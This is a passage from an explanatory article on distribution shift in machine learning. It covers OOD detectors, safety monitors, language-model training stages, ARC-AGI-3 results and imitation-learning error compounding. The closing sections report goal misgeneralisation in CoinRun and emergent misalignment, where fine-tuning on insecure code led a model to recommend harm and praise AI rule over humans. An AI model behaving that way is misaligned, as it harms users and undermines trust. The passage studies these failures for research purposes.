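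Real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, largely because most features are irrelevant to any particular difference between in-distribution and OOD inputs. When the researchers used OOD examples to choose the most useful directions in the features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than 10 points on average across four networks. But the best 32 directions for one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing what kind of OOD inputs the model will receive.

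Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 settings. A linear classifier with access to the labels separated ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to ID data matched its performance.

Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies. One, outlier exposure, trains the network to be unsure about a collection of foreign images. This improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of the known classes, which the network should still classify. They also tried adding an "other" class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

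Another remedy is to measure disagreement among many models that fit the training data. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited in-distribution data the models would all agree, even on inputs that remain just as unfamiliar. This happened in their test, where only a final linear layer varied. It need not happen in an underspecified deep network, because more data of the same kind may never determine a single model.

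### Where simple scores work

Simple scores nevertheless perform well in many tests. These are some of Hendrycks and Gimpel's results for MSP:

| Training data | OOD inputs | Average confidence on OOD inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | printed letters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Film reviews | product reviews | 62% | 0.95 |
| 15 discussion topics | 5 other topics | 65% | 0.75 |
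| Newspaper sentences | blog sentences | 93% | 0.61 |

The two lowest scores come from OOD texts that resemble the training data. Later studies found a similar pattern. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) reports an AUROC of about 0.90 for the energy score on the test set with the stronger shift. Several detectors in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reliably separated CIFAR-10 images from various kinds of OOD input, but their scores hardly distinguished those kinds from one another.

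Li and colleagues do not deny such results. Uncertainty and unusual features are indirect signs of an OOD input, and they work when the input produces them. However, a detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss many OOD inputs. Li and colleagues set the MSP threshold so that 95% of ID images were accepted as ID, then tested 14 ImageNet models on three OOD collections. On average, 66.5% of the OOD images were accepted too. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, 45% of the nature photographs and 48% of the texture images were accepted, although Zhang and colleagues class both collections as far OOD.

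Some poor results are due to faulty tests. Balachandran recorded an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the network had been trained on memos, and the detector's examples of normal documents included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. This mistake cannot explain the failure on dogs, which were absent from training. Balachandran also looked for signs of the same mistake in 24 standard dataset pairs and found them in only one, which was already known to be difficult.

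A detector that works with one network may not work with another. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently on ImageNet. The pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor did alone, so developers who change the training method need to test the detector again. Among networks at least as accurate as the standard version, higher accuracy came with slightly worse detection.

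Detecting unfamiliar inputs also becomes harder when the detector must accept familiar classes under new conditions. Zhang and colleagues added images with covariate shift to the in-distribution test set, so that a detector had to accept a blurred dog but flag an animal from a new class. All the methods they tested performed considerably worse with these images included. They also found that no method was best on every dataset.

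### Density models and simple images

Density models can fail to recognise unfamiliar inputs even though they learn the training distribution itself. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such models gave OOD images a higher likelihood than ID images. One reason is that models of raw pixels tend to learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what the picture shows.

This can favour simple foreign images, as an invented example shows. A model predicts each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image from its neighbours and treats its errors as Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its typical error is 0.1 on the training photographs but only 0.05 on a smoother kind of image that it has never encountered. Each value then adds

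(0.1² − 0.05²) / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.375

to the smooth image's advantage in log-density. Over the whole image the advantage is 1,152, which makes its density about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher than that of a typical training photograph. A detector that flags low densities would accept it.

A more accurate density model does not necessarily detect OOD inputs better. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred at 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data gives its highest density at 0 and the same density at −2 and 2, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives lower densities to larger numbers and reaches about 0.92, the best possible value.

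The same conflict appeared in real features. The Mahalanobis score relies on a Gaussian model of each class. As the researchers gradually replaced the model's covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, the model fitted ImageNet less and less well but became steadily better at detecting new classes.

Another test used a diffusion model, which learns to restore images after noise is added to them. The model was trained on ImageNet, but it often restored texture images accurately too, so its restoration errors could not be used to identify them as unfamiliar. It did reasonably well on nature photographs.

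A density can also reflect differences that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that accurately captures the frequency of each breed will treat any dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat, which doesn't help if the goal is to detect other animals.

### What learnability theory guarantees

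Theorists have asked when any method could learn to detect OOD inputs from ID examples alone. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of success. In uniform learning, one fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution that the assumptions allow. In non-uniform learning, the method still succeeds eventually, but the number it needs depends on the distribution. Their results are:

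| Assumption about ID and OOD inputs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Their supports do not overlap | impossible | impossible |
| A distance of more than τ separates their supports | possible | possible if the ID support has a limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the densities changes smoothly | possible | possible if the ID support has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the ID support is convex | impossible with two or more input values | impossible |
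| As in the row above, and the ID distribution has a density | possible | impossible even if the ID support has a limited size |

Even if the ID and OOD supports do not overlap, the space between training examples could belong to either distribution. A minimum distance between the supports removes this ambiguity near each example. If every OOD input lies more than τ from the ID support, a detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag everything else without ever accepting an OOD input. It wrongly flags fewer ID inputs as the training examples fill the ID support.

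Filling the support can take an impractical amount of data. Suppose the ID inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1. If each input has two values, the detector needs at least 16 examples to accept half of the ID inputs. If each has ten values, it needs at least about two billion. Real data usually vary in fewer ways than they have input values, which reduces the number of examples needed.

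The guarantee also depends on the representation. Dogs and cats differ clearly in photographs, but their features overlapped in the network that learned only airplanes, cats and trucks, so no distance τ separated them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between ID and OOD inputs.

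### False alarms when OOD inputs are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are. For 100,000 inputs, the numbers are:

| OOD inputs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
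| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

When 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, more than 98% of the alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.1% of ID inputs while detecting 95% of OOD inputs.

Many real detectors are further from this goal. In Li and colleagues' results, a detector that uses maximum softmax probability (MSP) and flags 5% of in-distribution images catches, on average, only about a third of out-of-distribution images. If 1 in 1,000 images were out-of-distribution, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

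The AUROC does not reveal this problem because it compares a random OOD input with a random ID input, regardless of how rare either kind is. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this in 2016 and also reported a measure that accounts for how often each kind occurs. Benchmarks often contain a far higher proportion of OOD inputs than an operator would expect. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests uses 45,000 ImageNet images and 49,000 images from new classes.

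Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of each one. A hospital might have doctors check 5,090 scans out of 100,000 to find 95 unusual ones. A car that analyses ten images per second would have a false alarm about every two seconds, so it could not brake hard each time.

### Detecting errors instead of novelty

An operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers may not need to detect OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues, who proposed judging monitors by the errors they catch, simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of every image, in 54 combinations of network and OOD collection. In most of the tests with new classes, the simulated detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified familiar images.

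The loss would be much greater if OOD inputs were rare. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary test images. If one of 1,000 inputs came from a new class, the network would make about 63 errors on familiar images and one on the new image. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the error on the new image, which is less than 2% of all the errors.

The best score for detecting OOD inputs can be useless for detecting errors. Krumpl and colleagues compared three scores on both tasks. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training examples in the features, and GRAM compares statistical patterns across many layers. The figures are average AUROCs:

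| Score | OOD inputs vs correctly classified ID inputs | OOD inputs vs misclassified ID inputs | Errors on ID inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| KNN | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM separated OOD inputs from familiar ones equally well whether or not the network had classified the familiar ones correctly, but it did not help identify the network's errors. MSP often misidentified familiar images as OOD when the network had classified them incorrectly. This is a fault in an OOD detector but useful in a monitor that should reject both errors and OOD inputs.

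Neither kind of monitor can detect concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, as in the steering example.

Because some errors are harmless, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, try to predict danger directly. They trained a small network in simulation to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the movements became very unlikely under the training distribution, so an OOD detector would have raised alarms even though the network kept the pole safely upright.

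Their monitor for simulated cars forecasts the next five positions and calculates the smallest distance to any obstacle, minus a required safety distance. It raises an alarm if the result is below a margin, which it adjusts after comparing earlier forecasts with what happened. The margin is set so that a share 1 − δₜ of past forecast errors fall within it, where

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target miss rate, γ controls the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest forecast was too optimistic by more than the margin and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin. A success raises δₜ by 0.0005, so it takes nine successes to offset one miss.

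This method, adaptive conformal prediction, limits the miss rate under any distribution shift. With these settings, the share of misses over T steps is at most 0.1 + 21/T, which is 20.5% over 200 steps and about 11% over 2,000. The limit applies to the average over all T steps, so many misses can still happen close together, for example at a sharp corner.

Lin and colleagues also retrained the forecasting network on runs from the new conditions in which its forecasts had been poor. The table gives the share of dangerous situations that the monitor caught, followed by the share of its alarms that were correct:

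| New condition | Forecast alone | With adaptive margin | With margin and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five distance sensor beams missing | 48%, 100% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Strong sensor noise | 79%, 97% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Five other cars instead of one | 82%, 71% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

The last column covers conditions that the monitor has already learned from. The middle column is a better guide to how the monitor performs when it first encounters a condition. With missing sensor beams, it caught only 56% of the dangerous situations.

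The monitor also receives the exact positions of the car and every obstacle. A real car has to estimate these from its sensors, often with neural networks. If those networks fail to recognise an unfamiliar obstacle, the monitor cannot calculate the distance to it and raises no alarm.

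## Language models and agents trained on very broad data

An OOD detector needs examples of normal inputs, but outsiders rarely have these for a large language model because companies publish little about the text they train on. A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. It produces an answer one token at a time, adding each token to its input before predicting the next. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs or playing a game, and returns the results as new input.

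### Three training distributions

Almost every long input to a language model has exact wording that never occurred in training. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different 20-word sequences, and even the largest collection of text contains a negligible share of them. Counting every new passage as OOD would be as unhelpful as counting every photograph outside the convex hull of the training data as OOD. It is more useful to ask whether the task needs a fact, rule or combination of rules that was missing from the training data, but the answer depends on how broadly one describes the task.

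Developers also train these models in stages, and each stage has its own distribution:

- In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text.
- In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate a much smaller set of examples, such as helpful conversations.
- In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers or actions, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Its inputs then include its own earlier outputs, so the distribution changes as the model changes.

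"The training distribution" has no single meaning for a model trained in stages, because an input can be common in one stage's data and rare or absent in another's. Pretraining may include many pages of Icelandic, for example, while the fine-tuning conversations include none.

Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs puzzle tests for AI, describes a likely case in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its earlier ARC puzzles use coloured grids, which language models receive as grids of digits. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model matched digits to the right colours in its reasoning, such as 3 to green and 6 to magenta. The prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours, so the model had probably learned these matches from ARC puzzles in its training data.

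Keeping the test questions secret does not fully solve this problem. A developer can have a model write millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the correct ones. The secret puzzles then resemble the training data, even though the model has never seen them. The foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Knowledge cutoffs

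A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. Questions about later events are a form of temporal shift. An election can change the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?", which is concept shift because the answer depends on a date the question doesn't state. Other changes add new inputs, such as the name of a product created after the cutoff.

The cutoff is more gradual than a single date suggests. People keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contain much less about the last months before the cutoff than data collected later would. Thomas and colleagues also found that excess loss on web text grew gradually.

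Developers can reduce outdated answers without retraining the model by giving it today's date and letting it search the web. This adds missing information that the correct answer depends on, like adding the car's speed to a steering network's input. Search helps only if it finds the right page and the model uses that page rather than an older answer learned in training.

A training cutoff limits a model's knowledge of facts more directly than its skills. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in the game Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's cutoff. This is one example, and because the game is a sequel, the model may have learned much of what it needed from writing about the original.

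### Chain-of-thought reasoning in letter puzzles

Researchers can train small models from scratch so that they know what the training data contains. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

The puzzles use short strings of letters and two operations. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. A shift moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem names two operations, and the model writes the string that results from the first operation, then the final string.

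On the combinations used in training, the models got every step and answer right. On new combinations, they almost always got something wrong:

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Intermediate string right | Final string right |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
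| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues explain that the models applied the most similar combination of operations from training. Suppose a model has to shift APPLE twice but has only learned to shift and then rotate. It correctly writes PPLEA, then rotates that to CCYRN instead of shifting it to PLEAP. In the last two rows, the order of the operations does not affect the final string, so the models reached the right answer through the wrong intermediate step. Correct-looking reasoning and a correct answer are therefore only weak evidence of each other.

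Changes of length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and often added or removed letters to match the training length. Models trained on problems with one number of operations failed on problems with a different number. Random changes to the wording of a question also reduced accuracy. Inserting a token reduced it more than deleting or replacing one, and changes to the letters or operations mattered more than changes to the rest of the question.

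The failures were easy to repair. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on data in which about 0.015% of the examples were of the new kind, it quickly learned to solve them.

### From letter puzzles to large models

Zhao and colleagues argue that their results hold for large models too. Models with between 62,000 and three billion parameters behaved similarly, as did two pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that the researchers fine-tuned on the puzzles. They also give a bound on the loss after a shift:

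R_Q(f) ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and the bound is meant to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ is the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs.

The bound offers little support for the claim that shift makes reasoning fail. If the test problems are entirely new, Δ is 1, and with B = 1 the bound allows an error rate of 200%, which every model satisfies. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the last term also does not apply to a model fitted to the same n examples.

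The training data in the puzzles were also very narrow. In the first row of the table, a shift as the first operation was always followed by a rotation. A model could learn "after a shift, rotate" and ignore the name of the second operation without making any training errors, which is an example of underspecification. A model that had learned thousands of operations in many orders could not rely on such a rule, but fine-tuning a large model on equally narrow data might teach it the same rule.

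Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles may not capture the variety of natural language, and that undisclosed training data make it hard to measure Δ for commercial models. Their theory matters most for these models, but it is difficult to test on them, because if a large model succeeds on a new problem, a supporter can always suppose that its training data contained something similar.

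The ARC Prize Foundation agrees that language models without chain-of-thought reasoning mostly retrieve and combine patterns from their training data, but it thinks this reasoning gave models their first real ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. In spring 2026 it still held that this ability was limited to subjects that the training data covered well and in which a program could check the answers.

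### New games in ARC-AGI-3

The foundation designed its third test, ARC-AGI-3, to measure adaptation directly. Each environment is a small game on a 64 by 64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player can use a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

The designers tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the other new games. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They published 25 games as demonstrations and kept 110 private. The private games' rules overlap little with those of the public ones. The foundation included a game only if at least two of ten ordinary people completed it on their first attempt.

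A player's score on a level depends on the number of actions:

score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the model needed. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Official runs stop a model after five times the typical human number, so a model that barely finished every level would score 4%. In March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, which means that it failed to complete most levels.

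Scores rose quickly after that. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the September model GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The model recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans in a compact notation it developed for each game.

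These scores are strong evidence that models can work out rules without being told them. They are weaker evidence that models can handle an unfamiliar format, because the format has been public since March and developers could have trained on thousands of similar games. The foundation cannot check what companies include in their training data.

A network with fixed weights can adapt to a new game because what it learns becomes part of its input. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard using an openly available language model. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a few actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files that it can read later. The model's weights do not change in response to the test games.

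In a game, a wrong guess about the rules usually has a visible result, so the model receives new evidence before its next move. In the letter puzzles, the model answers only once and has no chance to discover that it applied the wrong operation.

The games are still much simpler than most real situations. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, calls the September result impressive but considers its robustness the key open question and expects many problems with open-ended tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly reports that the November model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

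### How the test setup changes the score

The same model can score very differently depending on the harness, the software that connects it to the game. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward notes that the model selects. The provider adapter uses the company's own tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise a long history instead of deleting its oldest parts.

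| Model | Standard harness | With provider's tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's own test and the second from ARC Prize. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the other two rows. He also gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness, so the models' ranking also depends on the setup.

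According to OpenAI's explanation, this is a case of distribution shift. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning in the conversation and to continue from a summary when it gets too long. The harness used in July discarded the reasoning after every move and eventually deleted the oldest moves. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each step, under conditions that differed from its training. The games were equally new to the model with both harnesses, so the difference in score came from the conditions.

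Missing information could also explain the poor play, since a person who forgot every plan after each move would play badly too. The two causes are hard to separate, because restoring the model's memory also restores its training conditions. The September results suggest that memory matters a great deal. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it could reason before each move. With the provider adapter, its score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%.

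According to The Decoder's coverage of OpenAI's test, ARC Prize defended the common harness as necessary for comparing companies fairly. The foundation also worries about harnesses that contain human knowledge of particular games. In an early experiment, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. This concern applies less to the provider adapters because they manage memory in general and contain no strategies for the games.

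For someone deploying a model, the relevant score is the one from the harness most like the software they will use, so neither score is correct in general.

### New answers from known methods in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web search and 46 without it. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, until the experts found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

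The problems had new answers but mostly used existing methods. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem adapts a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. The researchers call these "turn-the-crank" problems. They could not completely rule out leakage, because some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

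Removing web access hardly affected the scores, although many problems need formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The background knowledge was therefore probably in-distribution, but the models still had to select, adapt and combine it correctly.

Small models failed at a much simpler version of this task in the letter puzzles, where they had to apply known operations in a new combination. The frontier models succeeded, so such failures are not inevitable in networks that write out their reasoning. These larger models may have learned a general ability to combine methods, or their training data may have contained so many combinations that few remain unfamiliar.

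Weaker models sometimes made the same kind of mistake as the small ones, solving a familiar problem that resembled the one they had received. On the spacetime problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published formulas for five dimensions without adapting them. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting values instead of those in the question.

*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, argues that a problem can be research-level without testing whether a model can extend a theory. It therefore tests separately whether models can derive published results and whether they can carry out analysis under changed theoretical assumptions. Chandra and colleagues also distinguish solving a well-defined problem from choosing one, and find that current agents are poor at switching to a better question when the original proves too hard.

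### How an agent's errors carry it into unfamiliar states

An agent's actions partly determine its later inputs, so one mistake can lead it into situations that its training data does not cover. Suppose a network learns to drive by imitating an expert who always stays near the middle of the lane. If the network drifts towards the edge, it receives a view that is not in the expert's recordings. It is then more likely to make another mistake and drift further. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out that this violates the usual assumption that examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

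Let ε be the chance that the learner chooses a wrong action in a state that the expert would reach, and let H be the number of steps in a task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the standard bound on the extra loss, up to a constant factor, as

min(H, εH²)

The square arises because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first error, and that error can also spoil more of the task. The first error happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the learner never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, a total of H − t + 1 steps.

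With an error rate of 0.1%, the expected number of lost steps is:

| Steps in task | Chance of at least one error | Steps lost if it always recovers at once | Steps lost if it never recovers | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

An agent that is right 99.9% of the time therefore loses, on average, more than a third of the steps in a 1,000-step task if it cannot recover from a mistake, but only one step if it always can. A test on the expert's recordings cannot distinguish these two agents because it measures ε, which is the same for both. The model cars that drove badly despite low steering errors on recordings had a similar problem.

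Ross and colleagues train the learner on the states it reaches through its own actions. An expert supplies the right action for each state, the developer adds these examples to the training data, and the process repeats. This helps if the expert can show how to recover from errors. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that if some errors are irreversible, even an expert who answers questions during training cannot remove the H² growth in the worst case. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) extends the analysis to continuous actions, such as steering angles, and shows that a broad class of ordinary prediction problems can be turned into imitation problems in which errors compound.

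Language models face the same risk when they write, because they are pretrained on text written by people but have to continue their own text. In TheoPhysEval, GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread to the later ones. This largely explains why it solved only 21 problems with web access, compared with 26 without it. Reinforcement learning can reduce the risk because the model trains on its own outputs, including its mistakes. An agent that checks its work can also recover from a mistake, as the game-playing agents do when they reject a wrong guess.

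### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

An agent can also remain competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else.

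During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random locations, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so nothing in the reward favoured the intended goal. The coin's position worked as a shortcut feature, but it led to a series of capable actions towards the wrong place rather than a wrong label.

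The reward was correct, since the agent always received it for getting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses a replication of this experiment to argue that a correct reward is not enough to produce the intended goal.

Di Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when more of their training levels had it at a random location. In the replication, placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level during training was enough to produce an agent that found coins anywhere. The new test positions were still far outside the training range, but the training data now distinguished the two goals.

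Experience in the new levels may also help. *CoinRun* (2023) compares a standard agent with one that kept learning in the test levels without reward, and reports that the second agent generalised correctly to the coin. A developer can use this approach only if the agent can practise safely under the new conditions before its choice of goal matters.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can change a language model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, such as recommending harm to people or praising AI rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers.

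In a control experiment, the examples contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the same questions. The change therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's behaviour towards the user, not just on the insecure code.

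The questions were ordinary compared with the pretraining data but very different from anything in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning rewarded insecure code but did not directly constrain other answers, so the examples could fit either a narrow change ("write insecure code") or a broad one ("behave harmfully").

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to fine-tune a model on a narrow task without changing its other answers. They varied the learning schedule for one task, but found no strong run that fitted the task as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This suggests that ordinary training tends to change behaviour broadly, although other methods or schedules might still keep the change narrow.

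The network's internal activity offers a partial explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed this activity on the training prompts and on the unrelated questions. The two changes pointed in moderately to highly similar directions, so training on the narrow task also changed how the network processed other inputs.

The model was more misaligned on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be after the narrow fine-tuning, using only the activity that each question produced in the model beforehand. A developer might use such predictions to decide which questions to test first, though fitting the predictor requires alignment scores from models that have already been fine-tuned.
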